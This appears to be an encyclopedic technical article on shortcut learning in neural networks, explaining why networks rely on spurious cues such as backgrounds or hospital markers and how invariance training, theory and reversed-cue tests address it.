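# Shortcut learning and invariance training in neural networks

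## What a shortcut is and what it means for a model to ignore one

Shortcut learning is the tendency of neural networks to solve a task with a rule that works on the training data but fails when conditions change. Training adjusts a network's internal weights until its outputs match the labels people have given to a set of images, texts or other inputs, but it does not specify how the network should arrive at those labels. If most photographs of cows also show grass, a rule that detects grass scores almost as well as one that detects cows, and the network may learn to detect grass instead. Invariance training is a family of methods meant to prevent this by pushing a model to keep its answers, or the rule behind them, the same when features such as the grass change.

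The field's stock example is the cow, which comes from a test in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial image tagger. The tagger labeled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore".

The rest of the paper describes a controlled version of the same test, which gives stronger evidence than a few photographs. A camera trap is a fixed camera that a passing animal sets off, so the background hardly changes between pictures. Beery and colleagues took 57,868 images from 20 such cameras in the American Southwest and trained a classifier on pictures from ten of them. It misclassified 19% of new pictures from those ten cameras and 41% of pictures from cameras not used in training. Cropping each picture to the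 animal lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate still more than doubled at new locations. Scenery is probably not the only cause, since lighting and camera type also differ between locations, though the cropped pictures still contain some scenery too.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped cases like these under one name and is the usual starting point for the subject. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that works on the training distribution but fails when conditions change, because it uses a cue that is not part of the intended task. The *core feature* is the part of the input that the task is about, here the cow. A *spurious cue* is a part of the input that predicts the label in training but is not expected to in use, here the grass. Spurious cues are in the data, whereas a shortcut is a rule the model has learned, so a dataset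 can be full of spurious cues without a given model relying on any of them.

### Why an ordinary test does not reveal a shortcut

The standard way to check a model is to shuffle the available data, train on part of it and measure accuracy on the rest. This detects a model that has merely memorised its training examples. It cannot detect one that relies on a shortcut, because the same pattern, such as cows standing on grass, also appears in the held-out data.

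Geirhos and colleagues built a toy example of the problem, in which a network must tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons are also smaller. At least three rules therefore fit the data: go by shape, count the white pixels, or go by position. All three also work on new pictures with the same layout, so more pictures of that kind would not distinguish between them. A simple three-layer network trained on this data did well on such pictures but dropped to random guessing once stars and moons could appear anywhere, because it had learned to go by position. People would go by shape, but nothing in the training pictures favours shape over position.

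Shuffling also removes useful evidence about which patterns hold across every source of data and which hold in only a few. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give the example of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST mixed them so that the training and test sets would contain similar writers. Arjovsky and colleagues propose keeping such sources apart as *environments*, which are sets of data each collected under one set of conditions, such as from one writer, hospital or camera. Beery and colleagues could measure their gap only because they had kept the data from different cameras separate.

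### Waterbirds

Most methods in this field have been tested on the same small dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird (such as a gull, mallard or albatross) or a landbird. The background is either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds appear on land.

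Two labels and two backgrounds make four *groups*, each containing the examples that share one combination of label and spurious cue. The table lists the group sizes from *ExMap* (2024) and the accuracies that *Just Train Twice* (2021) reports for a network trained by *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), the technical name for ordinary training. ERM looks for the weights θ that minimise the average error over the n pooled training examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ), where ℓ measures how far the prediction for input xᵢ is from the label yᵢ.

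| Group | Training images | Test images | ERM test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | 99.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | 72.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | 96.3% |
| Average, weighted by training images | | | 97.3% |
| Average, weighted by test images | | | 85.9% |

The usual headline accuracy, 97.3%, weights each group by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up about 1% of that set, so the average would still be about 96.5% if the network got every one of them wrong. A rule that used only the background would score 95% on the same weighting, with 0% in both rare groups. Researchers therefore report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, which is 72.6% here.

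Landbirds are about three times as common as waterbirds, so some of the network's weakness on waterbirds may be unrelated to the background. Comparing groups that share a label is safer. Accuracy is 26 points lower for landbirds on water than for landbirds on land, and 24 points lower for waterbirds on land than for waterbirds on water. The network clearly uses the background, but it also uses the bird, or it would have misclassified nearly all the images in the rare groups.

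How much the network relies on each cue can vary a great deal without showing in its average accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues trained the same kind of network for longer and also got 97.3% on average, but only 60.0% in the worst group. After a single pass through the data, their network scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% in the worst group, close to what a rule based only on the background would score.

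### Spurious for what purpose?

Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, calls a correlation spurious when it links the label to a feature that is irrelevant to the task. The survey notes that if the task were to sort the Waterbirds pictures by habitat, the background would be the core feature and the bird would be the irrelevant one. It also separates spurious correlations by origin. Some come from the world, since waterbirds do spend more time on water. Others come from the way people gathered the data, as when every waterbird picture happens to carry one photographer's signature. A larger and more representative sample would remove the correlation with the signature but not the one with water.

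Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in another survey, *The Clever Hans Mirage*, define a spurious attribute differently. They require it to be "non-predictive" of the label and to occur with more than one label, as water occurs behind both kinds of bird. "Non-predictive" is hard to take literally, because 85% of the training pictures with water show waterbirds. The definition therefore seems to depend mainly on the second condition, which *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* rejects in reply to an earlier version of the definition. It argues that a cue that matches the label without exception can be spurious too. This seems right, because if all 4,795 training birds stood on their usual background, the water would be just as spurious. A model's reliance on it would only be harder to catch, because there would be no rare group in which the failure could show.

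Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious if we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. By this definition, the conditions in which a model is used matter as much as its task. For example, a classifier that will only ever see pictures from the same ten camera traps loses nothing by using their backgrounds.

The settled definition in statistics is that a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 65 papers and found that very few relied on this definition. Researchers instead judged correlations by whether they were relevant to the task, whether they carried over to new data, whether a person would use them, and whether using them did harm. A correlation can meet some of these standards but not others. For example, a faint pattern in a medical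 scan might predict disease in every hospital even though no doctor can see it. The pattern generalises, but a person would not use it. It would not be a shortcut as Geirhos and colleagues define the term, because they require that the rule fail somewhere.

### Two causal pictures

Even so, much of the theory of invariance comes from the study of causation, where it matters whether the input causes the label or the reverse.

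In some problems, the input causes the label. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of product reviews that readers can vote "helpful". The text of a review causes the votes, but its tone may be associated with them for an unrelated reason. For example, books may get warmer reviews than other products, and book buyers may also click "helpful" more often. A model that predicts votes from tone has then learned an association that comes from the habits of book buyers.

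In the other picture, the label causes parts of the input. A film critic's opinion, recorded as a star rating, shapes the words of the review, and so does the film's genre. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, describe handwritten digits in the same way: a person intends to write a 7, and the intention moves the hand, which produces the image. They call predicting a cause from its effect *anticausal*. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) recalls the observation that classification problems more often seemed to be anticausal.

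The direction matters because different things stay fixed. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the mechanism turning a cause into its effect does not depend on how often each cause occurs. If the input X causes the label Y, new kinds of input give no reason to expect a change in P(Y | X), the probability of each label given the input. If the label causes the input, P(X | Y) is what stays fixed, and P(Y | X) moves with the frequency of the labels, by Bayes' rule:

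P(Y | X) = P(X | Y) P(Y) / P(X)

Suppose a long neck is visible in 80% of waterbird pictures and 20% of landbird pictures. If waterbirds make up 23% of all pictures, as in the Waterbirds training set, a picture with a visible long neck has a 54% chance of showing a waterbird. If waterbirds make up half of all pictures, that chance rises to 80%, even though the share of each class with a visible long neck stays the same.

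Whether image classification is causal is disputed. In a dialogue that closes *Invariant Risk Minimization*, one character argues that it is, because human annotators look at the pixels and produce the label from them. The other replies with the example of an X-ray whose label comes from a biopsy rather than from the image. The answer seems to depend on where the labels came from, which has to be checked for each dataset.

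The assumption about mechanisms explains why causal features and stable features often coincide. Arjovsky and colleagues state a strong version of this claim, that a predictor stays optimal under every valid change of conditions exactly when it uses only the direct causes of the label. But they count a change as valid only if it preserves the average effect of those causes on the label, so the agreement is partly built into their definition.

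Outside that definition, either of the two can occur without the other. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and the brightness of the night. Neither causes the other, but both follow the phase of the moon, so one could predict the tide from the brightness for as long as there is a moon. Similarly, a bird's shape doesn't cause its species, yet it is the feature a model is supposed to use in Waterbirds. The background also comes after the label, since Sagawa and colleagues chose it to match the bird, so causal direction alone can't distinguish the bird from the background. They differ because the link between shape and species will hold in new pictures, while the link between background and species may not.

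A causal relation can also change from one setting to the next. Veitch and colleagues note that an unobserved factor may alter how the input affects the label. For example, more detail might increase the votes a camera review gets but reduce the votes for a sock review. A model trained only on camera reviews would have learned a true cause of votes but would still fail on sock reviews.

### Two ways to ignore a cue

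*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) still uses Waterbirds. It gives the pictures to Qwen3-VL, a model that takes both images and text, with a prompt that asks which kind of bird they contain and adds, "Ignore the background for your answer." One can check whether a model ignores the background by changing where the data come from or by changing the individual picture.

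Invariance across environments concerns the source of the data. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine cow pictures from two countries, with green pasture behind the cows in 80% of the pictures from one and 90% from the other. The link between grass and the label "cow" varies in strength between the countries, while the link between the animal's shape and the label does not. The network's *representation* is the set of internal features it computes from an input before the last layer turns them into a prediction. To be invariant, a given value of the representation should carry the same information about the label in every environment. The idea is attractive because nobody has to identify grass as a shortcut in advance; comparing the countries is supposed to reveal it. But the environments must differ in how strongly the shortcut is linked to the label. Two random halves of one dataset would not,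 and if both countries had pasture in 90% of their cow pictures, grass would appear to be a stable feature.

Invariance across transformations means that the model's answer to a single input should stay the same when only the cue changes, as when the forest behind a bird in a photograph is replaced with a lake. Veitch and colleagues call the exact version *counterfactual invariance*: f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′ of the cue, where f is the model and X(z) is the input as it would have been had the cue been z and all else equal. This is stricter than requiring equal accuracy on every background, because a model can be equally accurate on all of them and still change its answer on many individual birds, if the gains and losses cancel out. The researcher also has to know which cue to vary and be able to vary it. That is easy when birds are pasted onto backgrounds, but much harder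 with the tone of a review, because changing the tone tends to change the content as well. The requirement also covers only the cue the researcher has named, so a model that gives the same answer on water and on land may still depend on another cue, such as the photographer's signature.

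## Why ordinary training prefers the shortcut

A network could classify every Waterbirds training picture correctly from the bird alone. The shortcut therefore can't be explained by the cue (the background) adding information that the core feature (the bird) lacks. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, observe that earlier theory mostly relied on this explanation or assumed that the core feature was harder to learn than the cue. They ask why training picks up a cue even when the core feature is both sufficient and easy to learn. Part of the answer appears even in a classifier with two weights.

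### A classifier with two weights

Suppose each input is a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂), where x₁ is the core feature and x₂ is the cue. The label y is +1 or −1, and every training input is y(a, b), which is (a, b) when y = +1 and (−a, −b) when y = −1. A linear classifier with weights w₁ and w₂ predicts the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its *margin* on an example is y(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), which is positive when the prediction is right and grows with the classifier's confidence.

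Training usually minimises the *cross-entropy* loss, which for an example with margin m is log(1 + e^(−m)). Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that lowers this loss fastest. Because the loss never reaches zero, gradient descent keeps raising the margins even after every prediction is right. If a linear classifier can separate the two classes, the direction of the weights tends towards that of the *maximum-margin classifier*, which gives every example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest sum of squared weights.

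In this example the maximum-margin weights are proportional to (a, b). Suppose a = 1 and b = 2, so both features predict the label perfectly but the cue is twice as large. Weights of (1, 2) give every training example a margin of 1 + 4 = 5. Putting all the weight on the core feature while keeping the same sum of squares would give a margin of only about 2.2. But with weights of (1, 2), an example with its cue flipped, y(1, −2), has a margin of 1 − 4 = −3, so the classifier gets it wrong.

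Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Blame Dataset Shift!*, attribute shortcut learning to this combination of gradient descent and cross-entropy. They analysed a linear task in which the core feature determines the label and the cue adds no information, and showed that training for large margins can still make a model depend more on the cue than on the core feature. They propose a loss that favours equal margins over larger ones. In the example above, weights of (1, 0) give ordinary and flipped examples the same margin, whereas weights of (1, 2) give them margins of 5 and −3 respectively.

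A single counterexample in the training data also fixes the problem, at least in two dimensions. If the training set includes y(1, −2), the weights must satisfy both w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 1 and w₁ − 2w₂ ≥ 1. Adding the two conditions gives w₁ ≥ 1, and the smallest weights that satisfy both are (1, 0). The cue gets no weight, however many ordinary examples there are. But networks trained on Waterbirds, which has 240 counterexamples, still use the background.

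Ordinary training prefers the shortcut partly because gradient descent reaches the maximum-margin classifier only in the limit. From a start at zero, the first step moves the weights along the average of yx. If 5% of examples have a flipped cue, as in Waterbirds, that average is (1, 1.8), which gives flipped examples a margin of 1 − 3.6 = −2.6. Later steps correct this, but the gradients shrink as the margins grow. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the cue's contribution to the output, relative to the core feature's, can fall as slowly as 1/ln t, where t is the training time, and that it falls more slowly when exceptions are rarer. At that rate, halving the cue's relative contribution requires squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million.

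Researchers tested this in neural networks by making two copies of each image, one with a cue that matched the label and one with a cue that did not. They then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates do not change the maximum-margin classifier, yet networks trained on the imbalanced set relied more on the cue.

### How memorisation undoes the fix

The other reason is that real inputs have far more than two dimensions. Suppose the counterexample also carries a mark, such as an odd patch of pixels. It becomes y(1, −2, 4), where the third number represents the mark and is zero in every other example. The maximum-margin weights are now (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). They give ordinary examples a margin of 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 and the counterexample a margin of 1/3 − 2/3 + 4/3 = 1, so the training error is zero. The sum of squared weights is 1/3, compared with 1 for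 a classifier that uses only the core feature. A new counterexample without the mark has a margin of −1/3, so the classifier gets it wrong.

The classifier has memorised the exception instead of learning from it. This happens only if the mark is larger than about 2.3. With a smaller mark, the classifier would still put some weight on the cue but would get new counterexamples right. If there were many ordinary examples, giving each its own mark would hardly matter, because each mark helps with one example and the cue helps with all of them.

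Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, analysed a general case in which inputs contain a core feature, a less noisy cue and many dimensions of pure noise. With enough of these dimensions, a model can memorise an example by putting weight on its noise, without affecting its prediction for any other example. A classifier that uses the cue has to memorise only the exceptions, where the cue points to the wrong label, while one that uses the core feature has to memorise every example in which noise hides that feature, which is a fixed fraction of the dataset. Because memorising takes weight, the classifier that uses the cue needs less of it when exceptions are rare.

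In an extreme case, where at most one example in 2,001 is an exception to the shortcut, the maximum-margin classifier provably misclassifies at least two thirds of the worst group. With no noise dimensions, and with extra weight on the rare groups, the error on that group stays below a quarter. The extra weight makes no difference once a linear model can separate all its training data, because the weighted and unweighted losses then lead to the same maximum-margin classifier.

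The effect also appears with real images. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair and the cue is gender, since few of the blond people are men. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks of different widths on it, with extra weight on the rare groups. The narrowest misclassified 25.6% of the worst group, while networks large enough to reach zero training error misclassified more than 60%. Average accuracy rose with width, so selecting a model by average accuracy would have favoured those that did worse on blond men. On Waterbirds, a small model misclassified 26.6% of the worst group, and models that fitted all the training data misclassified at least 42.4%.

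Memorisation can favour the cue even when the core feature contains no noise, as in the three-number example. Nagarajan and colleagues found that a linear classifier needs larger weights to separate a larger set of handwritten digits, perhaps because larger samples contain more hard cases. A few exceptions can therefore be fitted with small weights. Let r be the size of the weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all the data. They show that a cue with values +1 and −1 gets a weight of at least 1 − 2√r. With r = 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. Flipping the cue then lowers an example's margin by at least 1.2, enough to misclassify any example that had a margin of 1.

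### Simplicity bias

The classifiers described so far give the core feature some weight. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, trained networks that ignored predictive features altogether. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible from that feature alone. One piece is enough if all positive examples lie to the right and all negative ones to the left, but the boundary needs four if the classes alternate in five bands.

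One of their datasets has a simple one-piece feature and 49 five-band features, each of which predicts the label perfectly. To see which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the examples, which broke its link to the label. Accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the simple feature, but did not change when they shuffled all 49 others. The networks could learn the bands, since they reached 100% accuracy when trained without the simple feature.

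The result held for image networks too. Each picture in a second dataset had a handwritten 0 or 1 stacked on a photograph of a car or a truck, and each digit always appeared with the same type of vehicle. Four standard networks used only the digit, although one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

Shah and colleagues then made the simple feature less predictive than the others, so that it allowed at most 95% accuracy while each of the seven-band features still allowed 100%. The networks scored about 95% on new data and were at chance when the simple feature was shuffled. Their accuracy on the training data was more than 98%, so they must have memorised many of the examples that could not be classified correctly from the simple feature. Here the shortcut lowered accuracy even on data from the training distribution, so an ordinary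 test would at least show a few points of error.

This is hard to reconcile with the margin account. A classifier that combined all 50 features would have a much larger margin than one that used a single feature, so if training favours large margins, it should favour the combination. One possible explanation is that training enlarges the margin measured in the network's internal features, which can be large even when the margin in the input is small.

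It is uncertain how far these results carry over to natural images, because it is much harder to say what counts as one feature there. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) say that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data for this reason, and offer a rigorous definition for networks with one hidden layer.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2024) distinguish how *predictive* a feature is from how *available* it is, meaning how easily a network can extract and use it. They generated datasets with two features and varied both properties. Linear models showed little bias towards the more available but less predictive feature, but adding a single hidden layer produced this bias. A feature can be available because it is simple, in Shah and colleagues' sense, or because it is large, like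 the cue in the two-weight example.

### Gradient starvation

Simplicity bias describes which feature a network ends up using, and *gradient starvation* is a proposed mechanism for why it then fails to learn the others. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues coined the term in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They used it for cases where one feature occurs in every example of a class, another occurs in only some, and the frequent feature slows the learning of the rarer one.

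Ordinary training prefers the shortcut because of the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. Each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to 1/(1 + e^m), where m is its margin. This factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.007 at a margin of 5. Once the shortcut has given most examples a large margin, they contribute almost nothing to further learning, even though they also contain the core feature.

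Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, formalized this for very wide networks, which behave approximately like linear models during training. They define feature i as starving feature j if making i stronger lowers the trained network's response to j. With two features, they proved that starvation occurs whenever the features differ in strength and the same examples contain some of both.

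Their demonstration uses two crescent-shaped groups of points. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then moved the groups apart just enough for a straight line to fit between them. This time the network learned a nearly straight boundary that used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation did not restore the curved boundary. A penalty on the square of the network's outputs did, because it discourages very large margins and so keeps more examples contributing to the gradient. On CelebA this penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%, although that version had four settings to tune.

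### A proof for a nonlinear network

Most of the proofs above concern linear models or networks that behave like them. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed a network that learns its own features. It has one hidden layer, and both layers are trained. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is the *exclusive or* (XOR) of the first two: +1 if they differ and −1 if they are the same. The third number is the cue. It equals the label in a fraction 1 − λ of the examples (the majority) and is the opposite of the label in the remaining fraction λ (the minority). The other numbers are random.

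Neither of the first two numbers says anything about the label by itself, so a hidden neuron has to combine them before they are of any use. The cue is useful on its own. Training goes through three phases:

1. In a very short opening phase, each neuron's weight on the cue takes the same sign as the neuron's weight in the output layer. From then on, the neuron pushes the prediction towards whatever the cue indicates.
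2. The weights on the cue then grow exponentially. The weights on the XOR signal can grow at a similar rate, but they get a much smaller initial push, smaller by a factor of roughly √d. By the end of this phase the network's prediction is almost always just the value of the cue.
3. For the rest of training, the cue's growth slows because most majority examples already have large margins. The same large margins suppress the growth of the XOR signal, as in gradient starvation.

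By the main theorem, accuracy is then, with high probability, at least 1 − d^(−C) on the majority and at most d^(−C) on the minority, for a large constant C. As d grows, majority accuracy tends to 100% and minority accuracy to 0%. This happens even though the network has seen enough examples to have learned XOR without the cue. The theorem applies to the network after a particular number of steps, so it does not rule out that much longer training would help.

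The proof also requires λ to be far smaller than 1/log d, so the minority's share must shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. It therefore doesn't cover a fixed 5% minority, as in Waterbirds. The condition matters only in the third phase, where minority examples push the cue's weight down while majority examples push it up. If the minority is large enough, the two pushes eventually balance, but both groups still push the XOR signal up, so it can keep growing.

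LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence for what happens then. In simulations with d = 100 and a sufficiently large minority, several neurons learned the XOR signal after about 500 steps, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly. Other neurons still responded to the cue, and this division helps explain why retraining only the last layer can work.

They also analysed a simplified model of a single neuron, in which the signal grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ) once the cue has reached its balance, where λ is the minority's share of the data. The rate is about 0.40 for a 10% minority and 0.09 for a 1% minority, so learning the signal takes more than four times as long with the smaller minority.

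### Training as an evolutionary game

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, put more emphasis on the randomness of training. They assume that the network already contains one subnetwork for the core feature and another for the shortcut. They treat each training example as a player with two strategies, changing mainly one subnetwork or mainly the other. The payoff is the drop in that example's loss. The strategy with the higher payoff spreads from one round to the next, and a few examples switch strategies at random.

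An example's best strategy depends on which strategies the other examples use. With one choice of the model's constants, an example gains 1.1 if all examples use the core strategy and 0.8 if all use the shortcut strategy. If the examples are evenly split, those using the core strategy gain about 0.28 and those using the shortcut strategy gain 0.6. All examples would gain more if they all used the core strategy, but the shortcut is safer when the others are evenly split.

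Li and colleagues prove that in full-batch training, where every update averages over all the data, the examples end up on the shortcut strategy as random switching becomes rare. In mini-batch training, each update uses a small random sample. Some samples happen to consist mostly of examples on the core strategy, and in those samples the core strategy has the higher payoff. Under the model's assumptions, the core strategy takes over in the long run.

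Li and colleagues used Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9 and the digit's colour usually matches the label. Colour accounted for 25% of the variation in the pixels and the digit class for 17%, which fits their argument that networks first learn the features with the most variance. Test accuracy was 98.1% with mini-batches and 97.1% with full batches, but this is weak evidence that smaller batches reduce reliance on colour, because colour matched the label as often in the test data as in training. Smaller batches also lowered a more direct measure of shortcut bias, based on pairs of examples for which colour and digit disagree.

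Small batches don't always solve the problem, though. Shah and colleagues searched over batch sizes, learning rates and two other settings, and their best networks still used only the simple feature. The XOR theorem is less of a conflict, because it assumes batches so large that little randomness remains. The game also starts with both subnetworks in place, so it can't explain a network that never learned the core feature.

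### Where the explanations differ

In most of these accounts, the network initially learns the cue faster than the intended feature, and the examples that the cue classifies correctly then contribute little to further learning. The accounts differ on whether memorisation is necessary. It is central to Sagawa and colleagues' account, but the XOR network is trained on new examples at every step and so has nothing to memorise. Memorisation therefore seems to be one way a shortcut can persist despite counterexamples, rather than the cause of shortcuts in general.

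The accounts also differ on whether longer training helps. It should help, though slowly, when the maximum-margin classifier ignores the cue, as in the two-weight example with a counterexample. It should not help when that classifier relies on the cue, as happens once there are spare dimensions for memorising. In the XOR model, the outcome depends on how common the exceptions are. On Waterbirds, longer training greatly raised worst-group accuracy but left it far below average accuracy, so more than one of these effects is probably involved.

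Findings also conflict on whether a network that learns the core feature stops using the cue. In some of the simulations by Li and colleagues, the shortcut subnetwork fades. But the XOR network kept its cue neurons, and Pezeshki and colleagues found something similar in their version of Colored MNIST. When they reversed the link between colour and label at test time, an ordinary network scored 23.9% and one trained with their penalty on large outputs scored 67.2%. When they removed the digits and left only the colour, both networks scored 9.4%. The network trained with the penalty had learned to use shape as well, but it still followed colour when the shape was gone.

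## How researchers test which cues a model uses

Pezeshki and colleagues reversed the colours and removed the digits in Colored MNIST. These two tests measure different things, so they can lead to different conclusions about the same network.

A model uses a shortcut cue only if its prediction depends on that cue. An input can contain a cue that the network's representation does not *encode*, meaning that the cue cannot be recovered from the internal features. The representation can also encode a cue that has no effect on the prediction.

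### Reversing the cue

The most direct test uses examples in which the cue points to the wrong label. A well-known case is in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were only checking whether the premise contained all the words of the hypothesis. This rule works for "The banker near the judge saw the actor", which entails "The banker saw the actor", but fails for "The doctors visited the lawyer", which does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors".

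In MNLI, a standard training set for the task, 2,158 examples support the rule and 261 contradict it. Even those 261 are weak evidence against the rule, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks. A model could handle those 133 with a second shortcut and still rely on the rule elsewhere.

McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS from sentence templates. It has 10,000 sentence pairs for the word-overlap rule and 10,000 for each of two narrower versions of it. Each rule gives the right answer for half of its pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. Four models trained on MNLI were almost perfect on the first half and mostly scored below 10% on the second. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the models were following a wrong rule.

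BERT, one of the four models and a leading language model at the time, scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, like the example with the doctors and the lawyer. But Goldberg had found that the same version of BERT did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. BERT therefore seems to have had the information it needed but not used it for this task.

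Later models do better on HANS. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, used standard training on MNLI for both BERT and its successor RoBERTa. BERT averaged about 52% on all of HANS, barely above the 50% a model would get by always answering "entailment". RoBERTa averaged 74.5%, probably because of its stronger pretraining, since the MNLI data were the same.

A reversed-cue test covers only the cue the researcher thought of. A good score is also hard to interpret if the model has trained on similar examples. McCoy and colleagues improved their models' scores by adding HANS-like sentences to the training set, but a model could score higher by learning the sentence templates.

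### Testing at a new hospital

Testing a model on data from a new source can reveal a shortcut that researchers had not identified. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

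A model's ability to detect pneumonia can be measured by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A network trained on data from NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from NIH alone. Ranking patients only by hospital, without using the X-rays, scored 0.861 on the combined set. The network could therefore have achieved much of its 0.931 by telling the hospitals apart.

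The network scored 0.815 in Indiana, a large drop, but networks trained at only one of the two hospitals did no better there, scoring 0.725 and 0.756. The combined training data inflated the internal score without clearly making the network worse elsewhere. The Indiana figures are also imprecise, because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia.

Zech and colleagues then trained a separate network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. One cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but cropping it out would have done little to hide the hospital. In a sample of NIH images divided into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

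This shows that the X-rays contain the cue, but not that the pneumonia network used it. To test that, the researchers drew five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new data from both | AUC in Indiana |
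|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospital predicted the label more strongly, the network did better on new data from the same hospitals and tended to do worse on data from Indiana. This is good evidence that the network used the hospital as a cue, although the Indiana estimates have wide margins of error.

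Testing a network on X-rays from a new hospital does not reveal its reliance on a cue that works in every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so a network can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that performance at recognising collapsed lungs fell when X-rays with drains were excluded. Zech and colleagues warn that such a network might miss untreated patients in an emergency department, who most need the diagnosis.

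### Saliency maps and probes

A *saliency map* highlights the parts of an input that contribute most to a prediction. The simplest kind takes the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel, which measures how much a tiny change to that pixel would change the output.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, applied saliency maps to networks trained to detect COVID-19 from X-rays. One training set, built in a way common at the time, combined 408 positive X-rays, mainly from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 negative ones from NIH. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label. The networks lost half of their performance on X-rays from Spain.

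The saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the picture, arrows that authors had drawn on it, and markers labeling the left or right side of the body. A saliency map shows where a network is sensitive but not what it has detected there, so a highlighted lung might mean that the network has found signs of disease, or only that images from one source are brighter.

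DeGrave and colleagues tested the markers by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 for each image moved towards the class that its new marker came from. Any pasted patch might disturb a network, so they also swapped random patches of the same size as a control, which had a significantly smaller effect.

The researchers also found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets. If either was correlated with COVID-19 in both, a network could use it as a shortcut and still pass the external test.

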